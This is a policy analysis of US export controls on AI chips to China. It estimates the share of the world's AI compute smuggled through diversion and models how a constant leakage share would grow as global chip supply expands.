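# Can Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Keep Up with a Growing Market?

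## AI chip export controls and the argument from market growth

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The restrictions aim to limit the computing power, or compute, that Chinese companies and the Chinese military can use to train and run the most capable AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Some chips are still smuggled into China. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 made up roughly 3% of the world's stock of AI compute, with a wide margin of error.

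Annual sales of AI compute are more than doubling each year. If that growth continues, even a 3% leak past export controls will soon amount to a very large quantity of compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, could therefore hold the leak to the same percentage every year and still fail to keep the amount from growing.

### Chips, servers and H100-equivalents

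An AI chip is a processor specialized for the enormous amount of simple arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips for drawing computer graphics. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, they cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and one company, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes almost all of them.

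An AI chip works only as part of a server, a computer that houses several such chips (usually eight, for the Nvidia H100) along with ordinary processors, memory and networking. Data centers hold thousands of servers, and large orders, lawful or not, tend to be for servers. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip with the server included.

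Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than number of chips, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, calculates H100e by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The H100 became the standard unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

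The H100e unit is based on paper specifications, but real performance also depends, sometimes heavily, on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. H100e figures may therefore understate how fast the stock is becoming more useful.

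Compute can also grow faster than the number of physical objects to track. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 65% more of them than in the previous quarter, while their total compute doubled. The increase in chip count is more relevant to an agency that has to find the hardware.

### Who sells the chips

Nvidia and AMD design AI chips but don't manufacture them. The designer sends a detailed description of the chip's physical layout to a fabrication plant. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers this step at length. Google and Amazon have designed chips mainly for their own data centers, while Nvidia and AMD sell theirs. Several kinds of company can come between Nvidia or AMD and the final user. Server builders such as Supermicro and Dell assemble the machines, distributors and resellers supply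 smaller buyers, and cloud companies buy servers in bulk and rent out time on them.

By Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held about 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They have a great deal to lose from a smuggling case, so most diverted chips presumably come from the other 29%. If the five companies' share keeps rising, the part of the market that smugglers can easily get chips from will grow more slowly than the market as a whole.

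Diversion means moving a controlled chip from its declared buyer or destination to a forbidden one. In general, a company outside China buys chips it may lawfully buy, and some or all of them are then sent on to China. CNAS considers two versions most likely: shell companies that buy fairly small numbers from resellers, and cloud providers that act as fronts and buy in volume. Inside China, the chips are sold fairly openly on a gray market, because selling them breaks no Chinese law. In the largest indictment as of April 2026, according to Epoch AI, the US Justice Department accused employees of the server builder Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a pass-through company that was sending servers on to China.

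### What BIS does

BIS works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS can therefore claim authority over a sale between two companies in Asia. The seller needs a license if the item is controlled for that destination. BIS publishes the standard it will use to review each kind of application. A "presumption of denial" means a refusal is likely, while "case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open.

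BIS must also find out what happened after the sale. It carries out end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries to confirm that an exported item is at the declared location and is being used for the declared purpose. It investigates suspected violations, fines companies, and can place foreign firms on its Entity List, which cuts off their access to controlled American goods. Criminal cases go to the Justice Department. CNAS estimated that the documented smuggling cases from 2024 could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million. In the same report, it described BIS as under-resourced.

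Much of this enforcement work comes too late to stop the chips from arriving. Epoch AI considers detection easier than interception because catching a repeat offender can expose a string of earlier shipments, but by then those chips are in data centers. Authorities can therefore detect a respectable share of smuggled chips while seizing very few, and only seizures directly reduce the compute that arrives. Detection's other effects come from breaking up smuggling networks or deterring future smugglers.

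### The controls from 2022 to 2026

BIS released its first general controls on advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022. Earlier measures had targeted particular firms, such as Huawei, or the equipment for making chips. A year later, BIS tightened and widened the 2022 controls with a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From November 17, 2023, sellers also needed a license to supply the chips to any company headquartered in China, even for a data center outside the country. BIS restated that requirement in May 2026 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), after exporters asked whether it still applied.

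Nvidia responded to the thresholds with the H20, which the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, describes as a downgraded chip made to comply with them. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100e by Epoch AI's estimate, before the Commerce Department began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025. The department lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself.

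On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would also let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip. BIS followed in January with *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moved the H200 and comparable chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Among other conditions, it limits total shipments of a product to China to half of what American customers have received, and it requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they leave. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, about four times the compute that China could manufacture for itself that year. But in April, Epoch AI still called the effect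 on legal shipments uncertain.

The latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires licenses for chips in foreign data centers that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of compute, and for most sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion. It also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sees a clear long-term trend toward broader controls despite the reversals.

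The reversals still matter for measuring diversion, because a change in the rules can raise or lower the diverted share even when enforcement is no better or worse. Shipping an H20 to Shanghai, for example, was legal in March 2025 but illegal without a license in May.

### Diversion and the other sources of Chinese compute

Chinese companies can also get compute without diverting chips, by buying whatever foreign chips the rules allow at the time or Chinese ones, mainly Huawei's Ascend series. Domestic supply is limited. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee. It also estimated from customs and production records that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, counting Chinese-made chips, compared with 72% in the United States.

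Such figures show where chips are located, but a Chinese company can also use chips remotely, by renting time on them in a foreign data center without any hardware entering China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of the largest systems, gives the same caution about its own geographic data. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for entities trying to get around the chip controls. Much of this access was lawful, at least on the common reading of the rules. Epoch AI described it in April as generally permitted, subject to some restrictions on users and uses, and left it out of its smuggling estimates. The November rule now requires a license for remote access above a certain scale. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims in the rule about the legality of earlier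 arrangements contestable.

The analysis below treats remote access separately from diversion, even when it breaks the rules, because no chip moves to a forbidden place. But the two are substitutes. A company that can rent the chips it needs in Malaysia has less reason to pay a smuggler, and a crackdown on renting may send it back to smuggling.

### The argument in five steps

The argument from market growth runs as follows.

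1. The world supply of AI compute grows exponentially.
2. The leakage share, meaning diverted compute divided by world supply in the same year, stays constant, or it rises because enforcement grows more slowly than the market.
3. So the absolute amount of diverted compute grows exponentially, at least as fast as supply.
4. The strategic effect of diversion depends on that absolute amount.
5. So the controls eventually fail.

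Step 3 is arithmetic. If S₀ is supply in the starting year, g the factor by which it grows each year and ℓ the leakage share, then diverted compute in year t is D(t) = ℓ · S₀ · gᵗ. With ℓ fixed and g at 2.5, diverted compute is about six times its starting level after two years and 39 times after four. Step 5 also assumes that some fixed amount of compute is enough to defeat the purpose of the controls, and that this purpose is lasting denial. If the aim is instead to hold China back for a few years, controls that eventually fail may still achieve it.

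Premise 1 would be false if a shortage of electricity or money flattened growth in supply before the diverted amount became large. That has not happened yet. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the compute added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

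Premise 2 would be false if diversion were limited by something that does not grow with the market, such as the number of capable smugglers, or if the cost of enforcement per chip fell as fast as the number of chips grew. This premise has the least support. There is no obvious reason for smuggling to grow with world supply, and Epoch AI attributes part of the increase from 2024 to 2025 to tighter controls, which made smuggling more attractive. The stronger version of the premise, in which the diverted share rises, at least has a mechanism, since each violator runs less risk if violations grow faster than the staff available to pursue them.

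Premise 4 would be false if what matters is how much compute China has relative to the United States, because a constant share of a growing world supply need not change that ratio. Within a single year, BIS has written both a relative and an absolute standard into its rules. The January conditions on H200 sales were meant partly to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding America's. The November rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from getting enough computing power to train or run advanced models.

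## Measuring the share of AI chips that is diverted

Premise 2 is that the leakage share stays constant. The numerator of this share is the compute smuggled into China, which analysts can only estimate. They also have to choose the denominator, and the same quantity of smuggled chips can look like a small or a large share depending on which one they use.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt by the newsletter ChinaTalk to count every chip available to China, uses Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100e for the world total. On these figures, smuggled chips would make up 3.3% of the world total.

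Epoch AI estimates that 300,000 H100e would be about a quarter of the compute China had bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal supply of about 1.2 million H100e. Adding the 660,000 smuggled H100e brings China's total to 1.86 million, so smuggled chips make up about 35% of its compute.

The 3% figure measures how leaky the controls are, which is the kind of share the argument from market growth depends on. The 35% figure measures how much China relies on smuggling. It also roughly indicates how much smaller China's stock would be if enforcement had been perfect and Chinese buyers had found no substitute. The two figures can move in opposite directions. If Huawei doubled its output, smuggled chips would make up a smaller share of China's compute even if just as many were smuggled.

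Other denominators are reasonable too. One is Nvidia's shipments. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed that it shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips through October 2025. One could also exclude the chips owned by the five big companies that hold 71% of the world's AI compute, since smugglers have little chance of getting them. Or one could add the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates at about 1 million H100e.

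| Denominator, around the end of 2025 | Size | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI compute | 20 million H100e | 3.3% |
| World stock outside the five largest owners | 5.8 million H100e | 11% |
| Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips | 7 million chips | about 6% |
| Compute located in China | 1.86 million H100e | 35% |
| Compute located in China or rented abroad | 2.9 million H100e | 23% |

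The number of smuggled chips is a much larger source of uncertainty in the smuggled share than the world total is. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a mistake that had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100e, which is more than its median estimate for smuggling. The correction raised the smuggled share only from about 3.1% to 3.3%. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the number of smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, or from 1.5% to 8% of the world stock.

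### How Epoch AI reached its estimate

A smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China. Epoch AI estimated the total once from evidence of the first step ("diversion evidence") and once from evidence of the second ("resale evidence"), then combined the two estimates.

The diversion estimate starts from a database of twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and investigative journalism. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest case involves a college student with six chips. The two largest involve Supermicro, at about 141,000 H100e, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, at about 111,000. These two make up roughly 90% of the total, so the estimate depends heavily on what really happened in them.

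Epoch AI then discounts the allegations. It assumes that the Supermicro defendants sent between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, because the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth there but suggests that most of the rest also went there. For Megaspeed, its range is zero to 50,000 chips. It also applies a general discount for inaccurate reports, assuming a median accuracy of 80%.

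Finally, Epoch AI scales the result up for cases that nobody has discovered, by dividing it by the detection rate. A simplified version of the calculation shows how much this step matters. Taking the midpoints for Supermicro and Megaspeed and the other ten cases at face value gives about 190,000 H100e, and the 80% accuracy discount reduces that to about 152,000. The total is then:

- about 1.5 million H100e if the detection rate is 10%
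- about 610,000 if it is 25%
- about 190,000 if it is 80%

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a similar spread, with a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

So the choice of detection rate can change the estimated total eightfold, and there is very little evidence for any particular rate. Epoch AI's median of about 25% is based on comparisons with tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), not on evidence about chips. The report gives the upper limit as 80% in the main text but 60% in a footnote. The discrepancy has a limited effect, because a 60% rate would raise the lowest of the three totals only to about 250,000. The high totals, which are more worrying for the growth argument, come from the 10% rate, on which the text and footnote agree.

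The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells, so it doesn't require a detection rate. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, in line with newspaper investigations that found 70 to 100. It assumes that each sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these vendors, so the full number would be about 146,000. But the low ends of both ranges give fewer than 8,000 chips sold through vendors, and the high ends give 1.8 million. For 2024 and 2025 together, the median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

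Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale estimate, because both distributions have long tails of high values, and averaging draws from such distributions raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is reasonable if the two estimates are independent, noisy measurements of the same quantity. If one of them is wrong, a more cautious range would be the full span of both, from 180,000 to 2.3 million.

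In principle, comparing the two sets of evidence could also reveal the detection rate. If half the chips on sale in China came from known diversion cases, those cases would cover about half of the trade. But the evidence is too vague for this. The *Financial Times* reported more than $1 billion in sales of smuggled chips between April and July 2025, with Supermicro servers prominent among them, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of those servers the Supermicro indictment covers.

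### Other estimates and checks

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It simulated the two smuggling routes it considers most likely, shell companies and front cloud providers. As a check, it also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considered this data patchy and probably unreliable.

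ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025, which gave a median of 312,000 H100e. The table shows these figures alongside Epoch AI's, with 90% intervals in brackets. Epoch AI converted the CNAS chip count to H100e, and the result is lower than the count because some of the chips were older A100s.

| H100e smuggled into China | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
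| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The estimates are fairly close, but this is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because they aren't independent. Epoch AI modeled its resale estimate on CNAS's work, and all three groups relied on many of the same news reports.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, where $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100e, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e. That is compatible with Epoch AI's total, given that Malaysia is only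 one of several routes, but it would be hard to reconcile with the lowest CNAS figures unless most of the gap has a cause other than smuggling.

Searches of shipment records find much less diversion. For *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched Southeast Asian trade data for shipments that explicitly named restricted Nvidia chips and found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. Epoch AI's median estimate would be worth nearly $12 billion at the Supermicro prices, so this search found only about 0.1% of it. A detection rate therefore depends heavily on who is looking and how. Epoch AI's 25% is mostly a guess about what share of diversion prosecutors and investigative reporters detect between them.

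### Detection rate and seizure rate

A 25% detection rate means that a quarter of successful smuggling later comes to light. Epoch AI's estimate covers only chips that arrived. Its database leaves out attempts that are known to have failed, such as a shipment that customs officers seize at an airport. The detection rate is therefore different from the seizure rate, which is the fraction of attempted smuggling that authorities stop.

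Known seizures are small. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers that had been declared as computer components and were worth RM52.9 million, or about $13 million (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October, Malaysia intercepted another shipment, worth $12.2 million (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). At the Supermicro prices, the two shipments equal about 1,400 H100e, or 0.3% of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. Other countries seize chips too, but even if total seizures were ten times as large, the seizure rate would be only about 3%.

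Megaspeed shows how long officials can take to act on a suspicion. US officials began investigating the company in 2024 and carried out a check at its premises in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). But the company then imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). The Commerce Department didn't put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 23, 2026 (Rhodium Group, *Recursive Self-Denial*).

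It isn't clear that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Erich Grunewald, one of the researchers behind the CNAS estimate, reviews the evidence in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, mainly to rent them to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of them. Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 missing chips is the difference. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

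If Nvidia is right, the case should be removed from the database, which would lower the total in the simplified calculation above from about 610,000 H100e to about 430,000 at a 25% detection rate. But according to press accounts that Grunewald cites, a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies that took about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than all twelve cases in Epoch AI's database combined, although some of those chips may already be counted there. If there were no overlap, the known allegations would cover about 85% of Epoch AI's median chip count, which would mean that either most smuggling has now come to light or the true total is well above the median.

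Estimates for past years can still change a good deal. The detection rate for 2025 is also provisional, because it will keep rising as prosecutors and journalists uncover more of that year's diverted shipments.

### Did the share stay constant from 2024 to 2025?

Testing the argument from market growth requires the share of each year's new supply that was smuggled, rather than the share of the accumulated stock. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled compute roughly tripled, from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. World supply grew about 2.5-fold. If supply had grown at that rate throughout, about 12 million of the 20 million H100e in the world would date from 2025 and 4.8 million from 2024. Smuggled compute would then be 3.3% of new supply in 2024 and 4.0% in 2025.

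Using the median estimates, the share rose by about a fifth, but the uncertainty is much larger than that change. If the true flow was at the top of Epoch AI's interval in 2024 and at the bottom in 2025, it more than halved and the share fell by over 80%. In the opposite case, the share rose eightfold. Neither extreme is likely, because the same mistakes probably affect both years. For example, if the detection rate was really 15% in each year, both totals are too low by a similar proportion and the ratio between them hardly changes.

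The ratio does change if the detection rate changes. Suppose that prosecutors and journalists discovered 20% of smuggling in 2024 and 30% in 2025, as the subject attracted more attention. A threefold increase in discovered smuggling would then mean only a twofold increase in actual smuggling, and the share would have fallen. Such figures are also sensitive to new discoveries. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after news of the Supermicro case broke. The comparison could also understate the growth in smuggling, since many cases take more than a year to become public and more of those from 2025 may still be unknown.

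Whether the share rose or fell can depend on how chips are converted to H100e. ChinaTalk counts the 140,000 chips that CNAS estimated for 2024 as 140,000 H100e, so the diverted flow grows 2.2-fold by 2025, slightly slower than supply. Epoch AI converts the CNAS figure to 103,000 H100e, which makes the flow grow 3.0-fold, faster than supply.

Smuggled compute might grow along with the market partly because the chips themselves improve. In Epoch AI's estimate, the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000, while the average smuggled chip became about 1.8 times as powerful because smugglers switched from Hopper chips and A100s to Blackwells. Better chips therefore account for more than half of the growth in smuggled compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, where the two factors add up. A smuggler who moves the same number of chips every year will still deliver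 more compute if the chips are the latest generation. This gives premise 2 part of the mechanism it was missing, but it doesn't explain why the number of smuggled chips should also keep pace with the market.

Some of the increase in 2025 probably came from the H20 restriction that April, since the large gray-market sales that the *Financial Times* reported took place over the next three months. A one-time rule change could easily have produced the whole rise in the share. Two annual figures aren't enough to separate that effect from a steady trend, because any two points fit a constant growth rate.

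Epoch AI also publishes quarterly figures, but they add little information. It divided its 2024 total into quarters by assuming that smuggling followed H100 production with a one-quarter delay. That assumption may be sensible, but because the figures depend on it, they aren't evidence that smuggling follows production.

### Signs from 2026

A third year of data would help, especially because there were good reasons to expect smuggling to fall. The Trump administration had decided to let Chinese companies buy the H200, and prosecutors had disrupted several large smuggling operations. In a forecast for 2026, Erich Grunewald expected legal H200s to make up about 60% of the compute that China acquired and Huawei's chips about 25%. The remaining 15% would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally abroad. His central estimate of China's total acquisitions was the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia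 B300s, each roughly 2.5 times as powerful as an H100. Smuggled chips would then amount to at most about 120,000 H100e, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. With a world supply of some 30 million H100e in 2026, the leakage share would fall to at most 0.4%.

US officials approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to China, according to documents described in The Star's *US Congress releases list of Chinese firms seeking Nvidia chips* (2026). But by November, Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy. With so few legal chips arriving, Chinese companies had nearly as much reason to buy smuggled ones as before.

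It is less clear whether they could get them. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reported that the price of some servers with B300 chips had doubled to nearly $1 million, as demand soared and a crackdown on smuggling dried up supply. The price could have risen because the flow of chips shrank or because it grew more slowly than demand, so the rise doesn't show whether less compute got through.

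Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give the largest figure for 2026 in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade that year in public statistics alone, and estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China in total. Their main evidence is that China records importing far more servers of Taiwanese origin than Taiwan records sending there, because the machines travel through countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export, but the average machine from those two countries cost $350,000 to $450,000, and they argue that only AI servers cost that much.

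If all $11 billion went on AI servers at the Supermicro prices, it would have bought about 620,000 H100e. That is five times as much as Grunewald's forecast allowed for and more than Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. But it is about half of the 1.2 million H100e that smugglers would have needed to move in 2026 to keep their share at 4%, so the share could be falling. It could also be constant or rising, because Nanos and colleagues regard the figure as a minimum and believe that re-exports from the United States are an even larger source.

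The court cases of late 2026 can't fill the gap. The Supermicro case grew stronger in November, when a Taiwanese broker pleaded guilty on four counts, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The co-founder charged in the same case has pleaded not guilty. But the main events in that indictment took place in 2025, and newer cases are much smaller. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 servers with B300 chips, about 1,500 H100e, reached China. *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (Hart, 2026) describes another case involving more than $300 million worth of servers, or roughly 17,000 H100e. The Jerusalem Post's *Taiwan's Gigabyte tracks down banned Nvidia chips to Malaysian customer* reports that in November the server builder Gigabyte traced banned chips that had reportedly turned up in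 Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia. If the Supermicro case is any guide, the cases that reveal most about 2026 will become public in 2027 or later.

Based on the available figures, smugglers probably moved more compute in 2025 than in 2024. The figures don't establish that the diverted share was constant, and for 2026 they are consistent with anything from a tenfold fall to a further rise. A constant share of 3% or 4% is therefore best treated as an assumption to explore rather than a measured trend.

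## What a constant share means when supply multiplies

If the leakage share stays constant, diverted compute grows as fast as world supply, and analysts know that growth rate much better than the share. The 2.5-fold yearly growth used so far comes from Juniewicz and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). Their data don't yet include the next jump in chip performance, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026, according to Epoch AI.

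Other periods give somewhat different rates. Epoch AI estimates that the total compute of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Its older trend for quarterly sales by all the major designers is 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. That trend starts in 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge. A range of 2- to 3-fold a year for the next few years covers most of these estimates, and 2.5 is a reasonable central figure.

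Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the world stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100e, so companies sold around 13 million H100e that year. The 480,000 H100e that smugglers are thought to have moved in 2025 would then be 3.6% of new supply, rather than the 4% that steady 2.5-fold growth implies. This difference hardly affects the calculations below, because they start from the smuggled amount.

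### More chips or better chips

Compute can grow because companies buy more chips or because each chip does more. Epoch AI's quarterly sales data, summed across all the chip designers it covers, show that these two sources of growth can differ widely.

| Sales of AI chips | Third quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2.25 million | 2.70 million | 1.2-fold |
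| Spending on chips | $29 billion | $51 billion | 1.8-fold |
| Compute | 1.36 million H100e | 3.89 million H100e | 2.9-fold |

Most of the growth in compute that year came from better chips. This was also true of Nvidia's chips, which are the ones smugglers mainly deal in. Excluding the H20, Nvidia's sales rose from about 790,000 chips to 1.01 million, while the total compute of the chips sold tripled.

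A year earlier, growth came from the number of chips instead. Sales of the H100 and H200 tripled from 260,000 chips in the third quarter of 2023 to 790,000 in the third quarter of 2024, while each chip still counted as one H100e. The number of chips seems to rise quickly while Nvidia expands production of one generation, and compute per chip then jumps when the next generation replaces it. Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If that continues, total compute can grow 2.5-fold a year with only 1.6-fold growth in the number of chips.

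Inspectors' work would grow more slowly than the smuggled compute, because a server with eight B300s takes no longer to inspect than one with eight H100s, although it holds 2.5 times the compute. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 was 280,000 smuggled chips, enough to fill 35,000 eight-chip servers. If the total number of chips grew 1.6-fold a year and the smuggled share stayed constant, about 1.1 million would be smuggled in 2028, four times as many, with 16 times the compute. An agency would need roughly four times its present capacity to give each server the same attention, and each server it missed would hold about four times as much compute on average.

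Smugglers' incentives depend more on growth in spending. If the diverted share and the markup on smuggled chips both stayed the same, smugglers' revenue would grow roughly as fast as legal spending on chips, and therefore faster than the number of servers they had to move. They would have more money to spend on hiding each server.

World supply also includes chips that smugglers can rarely get, such as Google's. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips, or 2 million H100e, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Somala and You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. If such chips make up a growing part of world supply, smugglers can keep a constant share of the total only by taking a growing share of Nvidia's chips, which is harder to sustain.

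### Adding up the years

Diverted compute is D(t) = ℓ · S₀ · gᵗ, where g is the yearly growth factor of supply. With 2025 as the starting year, ℓ · S₀ is the 480,000 H100e estimated for that year.

Chips last for several years, so China's stock of smuggled compute is the sum of many years' deliveries. If D is the latest year's amount, the year before contributed D/g, the year before that D/g², and so on. Over a long run, the total approaches

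D · (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …) = D · g/(g − 1).

At g = 2, the total is twice the latest year's amount. At g = 2.5, it is 1.67 times that amount, so smugglers would have delivered 60% of the total compute in the last twelve months. Compute smuggled several years ago adds little to the total.

The table extrapolates Epoch AI's median estimates to 2028 to show what a constant share would imply if supply kept growing at the stated rate. The extrapolated figures are not forecasts.

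| Million H100e | Diverted that year, g = 2 | Total so far, g = 2 | Diverted that year, g = 2.5 | Total so far, g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (estimate) | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| 2026 | 0.96 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 2027 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 2028 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 12.4 |

The higher total for 2028, 12.4 million H100e, is more than 60% of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. It is also about seven times the 1.7 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using then.

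The figures for 2026 may already be too high. The suspicious trade that SemiAnalysis found would have been enough to buy only about 620,000 H100e, though that number is a minimum.

The starting point adds more uncertainty than the growth rate. Raising g from 2 to 2.5 increases the 2028 total by about two-thirds. Keeping g at 2.5 but replacing the medians with the low and high ends of Epoch AI's 90% intervals gives a range of 4.9 million to 33 million for that total.

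The calculation so far assumes that chips never wear out. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia chip at between three and six years. If every chip lasts L years, the stock still in use approaches D · g/(g − 1) · (1 − 1/gᴸ). With g at 2.5 and a lifespan of four years, retirement removes less than 3% of the total. With a lifespan of three years, it removes only about 6%, because the retired chips date from a time when smugglers moved much less compute. In the example above, scrapping every chip smuggled before 2026 would lower the total for 2028 from 12.4 million H100e to 11.7 million.

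Old chips lose their value for training the most advanced models before they stop working. Epoch AI found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. That loss of value also makes little difference to the total, as long as most of the smuggled compute is recent.

### How much time better enforcement buys

Suppose that better enforcement cuts the leakage share by a factor of k and keeps it there. Diverted compute in year t is then ℓ · S₀ · gᵗ / k. To reach any given level, supply has to grow by an extra factor of k, which takes

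ln k / ln g years.

Halving the share delays reaching any given level by exactly one doubling time of world supply, whether that level is 1 million H100e a year or 100 million.

| Yearly growth in supply | Delay from halving the share | Delay from cutting it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 2.6 years | 8.8 years |
| 1.5-fold | 1.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 2-fold | 1 year | 3.3 years |
| 2.5-fold | 9 months | 2.5 years |
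| 3-fold | 8 months | 2.1 years |

At the present growth rate, halving the share of chips diverted would offset only about nine months of growth in supply, even though a cut that large would be a very successful reform by the usual standards of law enforcement. A tenfold cut, which is about what Erich Grunewald's forecast for 2026 implied, would offset two and a half years of growth.

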